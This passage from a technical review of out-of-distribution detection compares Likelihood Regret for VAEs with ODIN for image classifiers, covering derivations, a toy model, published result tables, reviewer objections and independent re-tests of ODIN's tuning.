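Training sets the encoder's weights to values φ* that work well on average for the training images. Xiao and colleagues expect these weights to be nearly optimal for a new image from the same source, so that refitting them to that image gains little. For a foreign image, which the encoder has not learned to handle, they expect a larger gain. They define Likelihood Regret as

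$$R(x) = \max_{q}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,q) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$$

where θ* stands for the trained decoder weights and q ranges over the normal distributions that the encoder can produce. A high value marks the image as OOD. The name comes from online learning, where regret measures how much worse a learner did than it would have done with the best choice in hindsight.

The algorithm runs as follows for each image.

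1. Estimate $\mathcal{L}_K(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$, the importance-weighted bound with the trained encoder.
2. Make a working copy φ of the encoder's weights, starting from φ*.
3. Compute the gradient of the ELBO for this image with respect to φ, and take one step uphill with Adam, a standard optimizer. Leave the decoder unchanged.
4. Repeat step 3 until S steps are complete.
5. Estimate the importance-weighted bound again, this time with the refitted encoder.
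6. Subtract the estimate in step 1 from the estimate in step 5.

The refit for each image starts from φ*, so one refit doesn't affect another. Each refit needs many passes through the network, so the method is slower than scores that need only one pass.

This is the encoder variant, for which Xiao and colleagues use 100 steps. The latent variant runs the encoder once, then adjusts the resulting mean and variance directly for 300 steps. Both variants use a learning rate of 0.0001. The encoder of the CIFAR-10 VAE has about 1.5 million weights, whereas the latent variant changes only 200 numbers, the 100 means and 100 variances of the code.

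If both searches reached their optimum, the latent variant's bound would be at least as high as the encoder variant's, since the latent variant can set any mean and variance directly. But the encoder variant detected foreign images slightly better in the experiments. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the encoder restricts how far a familiar image's code can move, which keeps that image's regret low.

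Likelihood Regret is defined as the difference between two ELBOs, but the algorithm uses the ELBO only as the objective for the refit and then computes the score as the difference between two importance-weighted bounds. The score therefore depends on the number of importance samples, K, which Xiao and colleagues do not report.

### Why the decoder must stay fixed

A refit could also change the decoder, or both networks. Xiao and colleagues tested these options on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST digits as the foreign images:

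| Part refitted to each image | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Encoder only | 0.988 |
| Decoder only | 0.189 |
| Encoder and decoder | 0.124 |

When the optimization includes the decoder, the score ranks most pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in the wrong order. It does even worse on uniform noise, with an AUROC of 0.004 when only the decoder is optimized and 0.001 when both networks are. Xiao and colleagues explain that a decoder can overfit any single image, whether or not it resembles the training data, so the size of the improvement then indicates little about which distribution the image came from.

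If the decoder could memorize every image perfectly, it would assign each one a probability of 1, and the refitted bound would be 0, the highest value possible for pixels with discrete brightness levels. The regret would then be $0 - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$, which is the original bound with its sign reversed. Ranking images by regret would be the same as ranking them by the original bound, and would fail in all the ways described above.

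Some results fit this account closely. On the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, refitting both networks gave an AUROC of 0.195 for SVHN, almost the same as the 0.193 for plain likelihood. The results for noise don't fit the assumption of perfect memorization. Likelihood detects noise perfectly, but the refitted score almost always gets it wrong, probably because a decoder can't memorize thousands of unrelated pixel values in a short refit, so the likelihood of noise improves less than that of familiar images.

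With the decoder fixed, the refit can only search for a better code, so it can't memorize anything. The code is a bottleneck, with 100 numbers for 3,072 pixel values. Xiao and colleagues say that this bottleneck regularizes the refit, restricting the search enough to prevent overfitting. A NeurIPS reviewer asked them to explain how. The identity that splits the log likelihood into the ELBO and a KL term provides at least part of the answer. As long as the decoder is fixed, no code distribution can push the ELBO above $\log p_\theta(x)$, so an image's regret can't exceed the difference between its log likelihood and its original ELBO. This limit doesn't hold if the decoder can change.

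### A toy model

In a model where the code and the image are each a single number, we can compute exactly the quantities that a real VAE can only estimate. Suppose the code z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and the image x follows N(z, 1) given z. Then x follows N(0, 2) overall, and the true posterior of z given x is N(x/2, 1/2).

Now give the model an imperfect encoder. It always outputs the correct variance of 1/2. For the mean m(x) it outputs x/2, which is also correct, but never more than 1:

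$$m(x) = \min(x/2,\; 1)$$

The encoder might have learned this from training inputs that rarely exceeded 2. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance v is the squared distance between their means divided by 2v. Here 2v = 1, so the ELBO is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(x) - \big(m(x) - x/2\big)^2$$

Refitting the code's mean and variance to x recovers the true posterior and removes the last term. The regret is therefore the squared error of the encoder's mean:

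$$R(x) = \big(m(x) - x/2\big)^2$$

The table gives the values in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

| x | log p(x) | ELBO before refit | ELBO after refit | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.52 | −1.52 | −1.52 | 0 |
| 3 | −3.52 | −3.77 | −3.52 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −10.27 | −14.27 | −10.27 | 4 |
| −6 | −10.27 | −10.27 | −10.27 | 0 |

At x = 1 the encoder's output is exactly right, so a refit gains nothing. At x = 6 the encoder outputs a mean of 1, but the posterior mean is 3, so the regret is 2² = 4 nats. The refit improves the reconstruction term by 8 nats but makes the code less typical of the prior, which subtracts 4 nats.

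The input x = −6 is as improbable as x = 6, since the distribution of x is symmetric around 0. Its regret is zero, however, because the encoder's cap applies only on the positive side. A detector based on likelihood would flag both inputs, whereas Likelihood Regret flags only x = 6, for which the encoder's output is wrong.

### What the score measures

The same result holds for any VAE, although Xiao and colleagues do not derive it. Write q* for the best code distribution that the refit could find. By the identity above, each ELBO equals $\log p_\theta(x)$ minus a KL divergence. The refit doesn't touch the prior or the decoder, and these alone determine $\log p_\theta(x)$. It is therefore the same before and after the refit, and it cancels in the subtraction:

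$$R(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\phi^*}(z|x)\,\|\,p_{\theta^*}(z|x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q^*(z|x)\,\|\,p_{\theta^*}(z|x)\big)$$

The left-hand divergence is the encoder's total error on this image. The divergence subtracted from it is the error that remains even with the best normal distribution, because the true posterior may not be normal. So Likelihood Regret measures the part of the encoder's error that using the best normal distribution would remove.

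Likelihood Regret is the same quantity as the amortization gap, which Cremer, Li and Duvenaud had already defined in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) as the ELBO with the best code distribution minus the ELBO with the encoder's own. The name comes from the way a VAE "amortizes" the work of finding codes by training one encoder for all images instead of searching anew for each one. They used the gap to study how well VAEs work, not to detect foreign images. Havtorn and colleagues trace the idea of refitting the encoder to this paper and to a 2018 workshop paper by Mattei and Frellsen, *Refit your encoder when new data comes by*.

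An experiment by Cremer and colleagues shows that the amortization gap can change while the likelihood stays the same. They trained a VAE on MNIST, discarded its encoder and trained three new ones for the same decoder. The new encoders were weak because they had no hidden layers, and each produced a different type of code distribution. The estimated log likelihood was −84.70 nats in all three cases. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with the usual normal distribution and about 13 nats with each of the two more flexible ones. Since the decoder and the images were the same, the differences came from the encoders and their code distributions.

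Refitting the VAE to an image changes the lower bound on the image's log-likelihood but not the likelihood itself, because the refitted and original VAEs have the same decoder and prior. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless describe their score as the log of a likelihood ratio, with the image's likelihood under the refitted VAE divided by its likelihood under the original. Taken literally, that score would always be 0. One of their NeurIPS reviewers had noted, in a comment on notation, that p(x) theoretically does not depend on the encoder. Later papers have kept the loose reading. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (2021) describes Likelihood Regret as an improvement in marginal likelihood, and *Resultant* writes the likelihood itself as a function of the encoder's weights.

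The score may work because the subtraction removes the likelihood, which is higher for house numbers than for photographs. Havtorn and colleagues make this argument for their own score, which also subtracts one bound from another and leaves only differences between code distributions.

### Does the encoder err more on foreign images?

The score measures the encoder's error, so it can detect out-of-distribution images only if that error is larger on them than on in-distribution images. No theorem guarantees this. According to the summary of the NeurIPS reviews, Xiao and colleagues offer no analysis of why the method might work or when it might fail.

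Studies of VAEs make the assumption plausible. In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) trained a VAE on MNIST for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images). The bound on new MNIST images worsened as training went on, a sign of overfitting. When they kept the decoder fixed and refitted the encoder to the new images, most of the deterioration disappeared, so most of the overfitting was in the encoder. Cremer and colleagues also found, on Fashion-MNIST, that the encoder overfits more than the decoder. If encoders make larger errors on new images from the same source, they may well make even larger ones on images from a different source, but neither study tested this.

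If the encoder overfits, familiar test images also gain from a refit, and their regret rises towards that of foreign images. When Xiao and colleagues used four times as many channels in the convolution layers of the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.875 to 0.790, a drop they attribute to overfitting.

Familiar images have some regret even without overfitting. Cremer and colleagues measured the amortization gap on training images, with normal code distributions:

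| Training images | Average amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced to two levels per colour | 37.47 |

The gap is much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the simpler datasets. The three VAEs are separate models, so the figures aren't evidence of how one encoder would treat different kinds of images. A regret of 20 nats would be unusually high for the MNIST model and low for the CIFAR-10 one, so an image's regret has to be judged against a threshold set with familiar images run through the same VAE.

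*Resultant* works out when Likelihood Regret separates familiar and foreign images better than likelihood does. The argument also holds if one reads its likelihoods as ELBOs. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the bound before the refit and $\mathcal{L}^*$ for the bound after it. Likelihood separates the averages of the two groups by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[\mathcal{L}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{foreign}}[\mathcal{L}]$$

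Likelihood Regret with its sign reversed is $\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*$, so that a higher value again means "more familiar". It changes the separation by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{foreign}}[\mathcal{L}^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[\mathcal{L}^*]$$

This is positive if foreign images have the higher bound after the refit. House numbers already have a higher bound than photographs before the refit, and *Resultant* predicts that they will still have it afterwards, in which case Likelihood Regret helps. If foreign images have the lower bound, as noise does, the subtraction removes useful information and can make detection worse. Averages don't determine AUROC, which depends on the order of individual images, but the noise results match this argument. Likelihood alone detects noise perfectly, while the latent variant reaches an AUROC of 0.922.

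### How the settings change the score

Two settings determine how much of the encoder's error actually appears in the score.

Importance weighting corrects for a poor encoder, so the regret depends on the number of codes K. As K grows, the bounds before and after the refit both approach $\log p_\theta(x)$, and the difference between them tends to 0. In the toy model at x = 6, the regret is 4 nats with K = 1 but only about 2.9 with K = 2, and it keeps shrinking. A more accurate estimate of the likelihood thus weakens the score, which shows that the score does not measure a change in likelihood. In a real VAE the effect may be modest, since the number of codes needed to make up for a poor encoder grows roughly exponentially with the encoder's error. No practical K would remove an error of tens of nats. On simple images such as MNIST digits, where the errors of familiar images are only a nat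 or two, even a moderate K could remove much of the difference.

The measured regret also depends on how long the refit runs. Likelihood Regret is defined using the best possible code distribution, but the algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps. Adam typically moves each number by at most about the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the 300 steps of the latent variant therefore move each mean by at most about 0.03, compared with a prior standard deviation of 1. In the toy model at x = 6, the mean would move from 1 to about 1.03 instead of 3, and the measured regret would be 0.12 nats instead of 4. Cremer and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and stopped only after 1,000 steps without improvement.

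A refit this short can still rank images correctly. In the toy model, the bound rises more steeply the further the encoder's mean is from the right value, so a larger error produces a larger score. But the latent variant then mainly measures how steep the bound is at the encoder's output. If every number moves by about 0.03 in the direction that raises the bound, the gain is roughly 0.03 times the sum of the absolute gradients. ODIN's input perturbation adds a term of the same form, a small step times the L1 norm of a gradient. ODIN's gradient is with respect to the pixels rather than the code, and its method relies on familiar images gaining more, the opposite of what Likelihood Regret assumes.

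The encoder variant is less restricted. Its 100 steps move each weight by at most about 0.01, but small changes to 1.5 million weights can add up to a large change in the code. This could be another reason it detects foreign images slightly better than the latent variant. One could test this by running the latent variant until it converges and checking whether the difference disappears.

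## Experiments by the methods' own authors

In the original tests, from 2017 and 2020, each team compared its method only with others of the same type. ODIN was compared with the maximum-softmax baseline, and Likelihood Regret with other scores computed from a VAE.

### How the ODIN tests worked

In *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), the first version of the ODIN paper, Liang, Li and Srikant used a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet, both among the most accurate architectures at the time. They trained each architecture separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Wide ResNet had test errors of 3.71% on CIFAR-10 and 19.86% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.81% and 22.37% for the DenseNet. The published version added a 40-layer Wide ResNet, a small MNIST classifier and networks trained on only 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes.

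For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose the settings and tested on the rest. They tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the one with the lowest false positive rate (FPR) at 95% TPR. Some of the step sizes they report for the Wide ResNets, such as 0.0005, would not be among 21 evenly spaced values, so they may have searched more finely there. They also varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000 and found that the error rate settled once they used about 1,000.

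Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset as the test images, so the results show how well it detects a kind of OOD image that the user already has examples of. The baseline has no settings to tune, so it doesn't have this advantage. When they tuned ODIN on a different OOD dataset instead, the error rates were similar in most cases.

### ODIN's results on CIFAR-10

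The table gives the percentage of OOD images each detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs. It also gives ODIN's AUROC.

| OOD set | DenseNet FPR, baseline | DenseNet FPR, ODIN | DenseNet AUROC, ODIN | Wide ResNet FPR, baseline | Wide ResNet FPR, ODIN | Wide ResNet AUROC, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 34.7 | 4.3 | 0.991 | 38.9 | 23.4 | 0.942 |
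| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 40.8 | 7.5 | 0.985 | 45.6 | 25.5 | 0.921 |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.3 | 8.7 | 0.982 | 35.0 | 21.8 | 0.959 |
| LSUN (resize) | 33.6 | 3.8 | 0.992 | 35.0 | 17.6 | 0.954 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 6.3 | 0.988 | 40.6 | 21.3 | 0.937 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.999 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.000 |

The first row shows the paper's best-known result. With the DenseNet, the baseline would wrongly accept about 3,100 of 9,000 Tiny ImageNet crops as in-distribution, and ODIN would accept about 390.

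On the Wide ResNet, the more accurate classifier of the two, ODIN still failed to detect about a fifth to a quarter of the out-of-distribution photographs. The baseline's error rates on photographs were similar for both networks, so ODIN's two steps helped less on the Wide ResNet.

On the Wide ResNet, ODIN's improvement is much less visible in AUROC than in FPR. On the Tiny ImageNet crops, AUROC rose only from 0.929 to 0.942, while the FPR fell by 15.5 percentage points. ODIN's gain was concentrated near the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of accepted images that are familiar, was slightly worse than the baseline's on two of the sets. It fell from 0.897 to 0.890 on resized Tiny ImageNet and from 0.917 to 0.912 on iSUN.

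In some of the tests with MNIST digits, the baseline already accepted at most 0.1% of noise images and of CIFAR-10 photographs converted to black and white. ODIN reduced these rates to zero.

ODIN tends to wrongly reject in-distribution photographs that are harder to classify. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The DenseNet classifier labelled 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only about 82% of the rejected ones. These rejections count as errors in the tests, but in practice some of them would prevent a wrong label.

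### How much each step contributes

On the LSUN crops, the best setting for all three networks trained on CIFAR-10 was T = 1000 with a step size of zero, which means no perturbation. The fall in FPR there, from 39.3% to 8.7% on the DenseNet, therefore comes from the temperature alone. Liang and colleagues also applied this setting to the other OOD sets, so the effect of temperature can be separated from that of perturbation. The table compares this setting with the one tuned on each set. For the LSUN crops, the "both" columns instead use the settings tuned on Tiny ImageNet crops. All numbers are FPRs at 95% TPR, in percent, and a few differ slightly from those in the main results.

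| OOD set | DenseNet, baseline | DenseNet, temperature only | DenseNet, both | Wide ResNet, baseline | Wide ResNet, temperature only | Wide ResNet, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 23.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 45.6 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 35.0 | 21.8 | 28.1 |
| LSUN (resize) | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 | 35.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
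| iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 40.6 | 28.9 | 21.3 |

The temperature produced most of the improvement. With the DenseNet, it lowered the FPR on the Tiny ImageNet crops by 28 percentage points, out of a total drop of 30. The perturbation mattered more for the resized images than for the crops. It roughly halved the errors that remained after temperature scaling with the DenseNet, and it contributed almost half of the total improvement on resized LSUN with the Wide ResNet.

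The perturbation made detection worse on the LSUN crops, raising the FPR from 8.1% to 13.8% on the DenseNet and from 21.8% to 28.1% on the Wide ResNet. Since the threshold always accepts 95% of familiar images, the scores of many crops must have risen more than those of the familiar photographs near the threshold. The premise that familiar images gain more from the perturbation therefore fails for at least one ordinary set of photographs, even on the networks where Liang and colleagues observed the larger gradients.

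### When a temperature of 1 was best

Liang and colleagues list the chosen temperature for 66 combinations of network, training set and OOD set, excluding the MNIST classifier. They chose 1000 in 55 cases and 1 in the other 11, and didn't choose any of the eight values in between. In eight of those 11 cases, the OOD images were noise and the network was trained on CIFAR-100 or on 80 of its classes. In the other three, the OOD images came from the remaining 20 classes.

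A high temperature does not always work well. In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues fixed T at 1000 and tuned only the step size. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, both the baseline and ODIN then accepted 100% of the Gaussian noise images at 95% TPR. ODIN raised the AUROC from 0.305 to 0.459, which is still worse than guessing. For uniform noise, it raised the AUROC from 0.432 to 0.830, but the FPR only fell from 100% to 99.8%. When Liang and colleagues later searched over temperatures, they chose T = 1 for both types of noise.

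CIFAR-100 was also harder with photographs as the foreign images. In the first version, the DenseNet baseline accepted 60% to 85% of them, depending on the set, and ODIN accepted 17% to 65%. The published version uses different step sizes for CIFAR-100, so these ranges apply only to the earlier tests.

### Foreign images that resemble the training data

ODIN helped much less when the foreign images came from a closely related dataset. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the foreign set, ODIN lowered the FPR from 57.1% to 47.2% and raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.898. When the datasets were swapped, the FPR fell only from 81.8% to 81.4% and the AUROC rose only from 0.761 to 0.767. Liang and colleagues suggest that the second task is harder because the DenseNet classifies CIFAR-100 less accurately, with about 77% of test images labelled correctly against 95% for CIFAR-10.

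The hardest test was the split of CIFAR-100 into 80 in-distribution and 20 out-of-distribution classes, where ODIN reduced the FPR only from 84.1% to 81.1%. All these images come from the same collection and share its format and style, so the detector has to rely on their content. Liang and colleagues also measured the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two samples. It was 0.057 between the 80 classes and the other 20, compared with 0.095 for resized Tiny ImageNet and 0.43 for LSUN crops.

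In this test, all three networks used T = 1 and a step of 0.0002 or less. T = 1 with a step of zero is the maximum-softmax baseline, so the search had found almost no benefit from ODIN's temperature scaling or input perturbation.

### How the Likelihood Regret tests worked

Xiao and colleagues trained one VAE on Fashion-MNIST for 100 epochs and another on CIFAR-10 for 200. Both are small, with four convolution layers in the encoder and four in the decoder. The researchers gave the Fashion-MNIST model only the first channel of colour images, and gave the CIFAR-10 model three copies of the single channel in greyscale images. The tables use 5,000 random images from the in-distribution dataset and 5,000 from each out-of-distribution dataset.

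Likelihood Regret used the same number of refitting steps and the same learning rate for every foreign set. Unlike ODIN, it was therefore not tuned on a set of foreign images, and its results better indicate how it would perform on images that nobody anticipated.

The comparison includes three other scores, all computed here from a VAE:

- The likelihood ratio, from Ren and colleagues, compares the image's likelihood under the main model with its likelihood under a "background" model. The background model learns from training images in which random values replace 10% to 30% of the pixels. It should capture general image statistics but not the content, so the ratio should reflect the content.
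- Input complexity, from Serrà and colleagues, corrects for the tendency of simple images to get high likelihoods. It compresses the image without loss, as a PNG or JPEG2000 file, and subtracts the file's length from the negative log likelihood.
- Latent Mahalanobis distance, from Denouden and colleagues, adds the reconstruction error to the distance between the image's code and the average code of the training images. The distance takes into account how widely the training codes spread in each direction.

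Xiao and colleagues tried background models with 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels replaced and used the best one for each training set, so the competing method had some tuning.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows AUROC for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, from a preprint of the paper. The published version has 0.875 instead of 0.873 for the encoder variant on SVHN, and 0.714 instead of 0.757 on CelebA.

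| OOD set | Encoder variant | Latent variant | Likelihood | Input complexity (PNG) | Likelihood ratio | Latent Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.027 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.074 | 0.992 | 0.807 | 0.183 |
| SVHN | 0.873 | 0.845 | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.279 |
| LSUN (resize) | 0.691 | 0.640 | 0.524 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.527 |
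| CelebA | 0.757 | 0.690 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.576 |
| Uniform noise | 0.994 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Constant images | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

The encoder variant has the highest AUROC on three of the seven datasets (MNIST, LSUN and CelebA). Input complexity does better than the encoder variant on SVHN, the case that motivated this line of work. At 80% TPR, the FPR on SVHN is 18% for the encoder variant and 5% for input complexity with PNG.

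The better argument for Likelihood Regret is that its lowest AUROC in the table is 0.691, while each rival falls below 0.3 on at least one dataset. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a score ranks most pairs of in-distribution and foreign images the wrong way round, so someone who doesn't know what kind of foreign image will arrive has good reason to prefer Likelihood Regret.

But 0.691 is itself a weak result, because it means that in about three of ten random pairs, the CIFAR-10 photograph is scored as more out-of-distribution than the LSUN scene. At 80% TPR, the FPR is 46% for LSUN and 37% for CelebA. Xiao and colleagues note that none of the scores does well on these two sets. They explain that the images have textures similar to those of CIFAR-10, which makes them hard to tell apart for a model trained without class labels.

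### Why the rival scores fail

Input complexity fails on noise because noise hardly compresses. Subtracting the length of its compressed file lowers its score so much that noise is rated more familiar than photographs. The correction can work only if the model also assigns noise a very low likelihood, but the VAE's average bits per dimension rise by only 1.86 from CIFAR-10 to noise, compared with 5.33 for Glow and 6.60 for PixelCNN.

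The VAE's figure probably has the wrong unit. Its average for noise is 5.98, but no model can average fewer than 8 bits per value on independent, uniform noise with 256 levels. An average of 5.98 would be possible in nats, since 8 bits are about 5.55 nats. The VAE's gap would then be about 2.7 bits. That is still the smallest of the three gaps, so the explanation holds.

The failure also occurs with models other than VAEs. Xiao and colleagues computed input complexity with Glow as well, swapping the familiar and foreign datasets used in the usual tests. The AUROC was 0.518 with SVHN as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the foreign one, and 0.633 with MNIST as familiar and Fashion-MNIST as foreign.

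The likelihood ratio does poorly with VAEs for a different reason. It compares how well the main model and the background model predict individual pixels, but a VAE's short code smooths out that detail, so the two models differ too little. On SVHN it scores 0.265, not much better than the 0.193 of plain likelihood.

### Results on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN

The task is easier with Fashion-MNIST as the familiar set. The foreign sets also include KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and notMNIST (letters in various typefaces). In the preprint, the encoder variant's AUROC is at least 0.994 on all seven foreign sets. The competing methods do better than on CIFAR-10 but are still weak on some sets. Input complexity gets 0.453 on noise with PNG and 0.553 on MNIST with JPEG2000. The likelihood ratio gets 0.775 on constant images. Latent Mahalanobis distance gets its lowest AUROC, 0.877, on MNIST.

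The published paper gives two AUROC values for Likelihood Regret on MNIST digits against Fashion-MNIST: 0.999 in a plot and 0.988 in its main table. The plot uses 1,000 random images from each dataset and the table uses 5,000, but this may not fully explain the gap of 0.011. With 1,000 images from each dataset, random sampling typically moves an AUROC near 0.99 by only 0.002 or 0.003. The two values may also come from separate training runs. The table's value is the better one to quote because it is based on more images.

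With the VAE trained on SVHN, plain likelihood detects CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.924 for the encoder variant of Likelihood Regret and 0.842 for the latent variant. This fits the argument in *Resultant* that Likelihood Regret can do worse than likelihood when out-of-distribution images have a lower likelihood bound than in-distribution images. But on constant images, both variants get an AUROC of 1 and likelihood gets 0.213.

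### Changes to the VAE

Xiao and colleagues varied the number of channels in the convolutional layers to test whether the results depend on model size. The table gives the encoder variant's AUROC for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, with sizes relative to the original model.

| OOD set | ¼ of the channels | ½ of the channels | 2 times the channels | 4 times the channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.814 | 0.790 |
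| LSUN (resize) | 0.641 | 0.652 | 0.635 | 0.611 |
| CelebA | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.793 | 0.753 |
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Constant images | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.962 |

Changing the VAE's size never makes the score fail, but it does affect accuracy on the difficult sets. A VAE with half the channels does as well on SVHN as the original, and larger ones do worse. On CelebA, the best result comes at twice the original size. If overfitting explains the decline on SVHN, as Xiao and colleagues believe, it does not affect all out-of-distribution images equally. For VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST, size makes little difference, and the AUROC for MNIST digits stays between 0.966 and 0.986 across the four altered sizes.

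Xiao and colleagues also tested β-VAEs, which multiply the KL term in the ELBO by a factor β during training. A β of 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and a larger β keeps codes closer to the prior but worsens reconstruction. They found that β-VAEs behave much like ordinary VAEs when used for detection.

### What the reviewers questioned

A NeurIPS reviewer of Xiao and colleagues' paper objected that the likelihood ratio and input complexity were designed for models such as Glow and PixelCNN. To the reviewer, testing them only on VAEs seemed unfair and gave no guidance to researchers who can choose the model as well as the score. Xiao and colleagues responded by testing Likelihood Regret on Glow and PixelCNN, refitting only the last part of each network to avoid overfitting. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.894 for Glow and 0.889 for PixelCNN, slightly higher than for the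 VAE. On LSUN it was 0.643 for Glow and 0.686 for PixelCNN.

The reviewer raised the paper's rating but found the new tests "a bit rushed". According to the summary of the reviews of Xiao and colleagues' paper, one reviewer found the experiments insufficient or hasty. The new tests also measure something different from the original score, because Glow and PixelCNN have no encoder whose error the score could measure, so refitting them changes the likelihood itself.

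Another reviewer asked for a test with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution set. Likelihood Regret got an AUROC of 0.582, compared with 0.489 for plain likelihood. The reviewer called this "a bit disappointing" but accepted it as an improvement over other likelihood-based scores.

The same reviewer asked why anyone would use a VAE for detection when detectors based on classifiers seem to work better. Xiao and colleagues answered that many systems learn from unlabelled data and so have no classifier. They did not test ODIN for the same reason, since it needs one. Liang and colleagues published almost three years before Likelihood Regret existed, so neither team ran both methods on the same images.

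## Independent re-tests and the dispute over tuning

The main objection to ODIN's original results is about how Liang and colleagues chose its settings. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) list the ODIN paper among those that chose their settings using test images, and warn that this practice makes results look too good. This criticism is slightly overstated, because Liang and colleagues tuned and tested ODIN on different images, though both sets came from the same collection.

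In ODIN's defence, Liang and colleagues say that tuning it on a different OOD set usually had little effect on its error rates. This is unsurprising for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, because six of the seven tuning sets led to the same temperature and step size. Tuning on the seventh, the LSUN crops, selected no perturbation and raised the FPR on resized Tiny ImageNet from 7.5% to 14.9%. The chosen settings varied more for the Wide ResNet, where tuning on any set other than the LSUN crops raised the FPR on those crops from 21.8% to between 28.1% and 31.3%.

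Even the worst of these mismatched settings beat the maximum-softmax baseline, so tuning on the right set accounts for only part of ODIN's advantage on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues report no such test for CIFAR-100, where the best settings differed much more, with steps ranging from 0.0018 to 0.0038 for the DenseNet. Every setting they compared was still tuned on OOD images of some kind.

### Choosing the step size without OOD images

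Hsu and colleagues removed OOD images from the tuning altogether. With T fixed at 1000, their rule of choosing the step that most raises the scores of familiar images is

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{val}}} S(\tilde{x}_\varepsilon)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_\varepsilon$ is the image after a perturbation of size ε. The search needs no class labels and produces one step size for all OOD sets. The table shows the AUROC of the baseline and of ODIN under this rule on DenseNets, averaged over three runs.

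| OOD set | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, ODIN | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 0.921 | 0.882 | 0.790 | 0.905 |
| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 0.915 | 0.901 | 0.764 | 0.911 |
| LSUN (crop) | 0.930 | 0.913 | 0.786 | 0.899 |
| LSUN (resize) | 0.939 | 0.929 | 0.782 | 0.930 |
| iSUN | 0.930 | 0.922 | 0.768 | 0.916 |
| Uniform noise | 0.954 | 0.989 | 0.650 | 0.914 |
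| Gaussian noise | 0.940 | 0.986 | 0.480 | 0.620 |

Hsu and colleagues write that even without OOD tuning, ODIN is still significantly better than the baseline. That is true for CIFAR-100, but with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, ODIN has a lower AUROC than the baseline on all five sets of photographs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it beats the baseline on four of the five.

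It is hard to say how much of the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the tuning rule. ODIN accepted 52.2% of the Tiny ImageNet crops in this test, compared with 4.3% in the original one, but the networks also differ. The baseline did worse on the retrained DenseNets too, accepting 50.0% of the crops instead of 34.7%. The step size is another possible cause. Temperature scaling alone had brought the FPR down to 6.6% in the original test, but the six candidate steps start at 0.0025, almost twice the usual 0.0014, and don't include zero. The rule therefore always applies a perturbation, even when it does harm.

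A comparison with tuned ODIN has the same problem. Hsu and colleagues quote figures from another team's DenseNets, with settings tuned on each OOD set. On resized Tiny ImageNet, tuned ODIN reached an AUROC of 0.985 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, well above the 0.901 in the table. With CIFAR-100 it reached only 0.852, below the 0.911 that ODIN achieved without OOD images. Tuning on OOD images should not lead to settings that are so much worse, so the difference probably comes from the separately trained networks or the different range of steps.

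The full Generalized ODIN method also changes the classifier. Its starting point is that a softmax classifier reports the probability of a class on the assumption that the image is in-distribution. By the rule for conditional probability,

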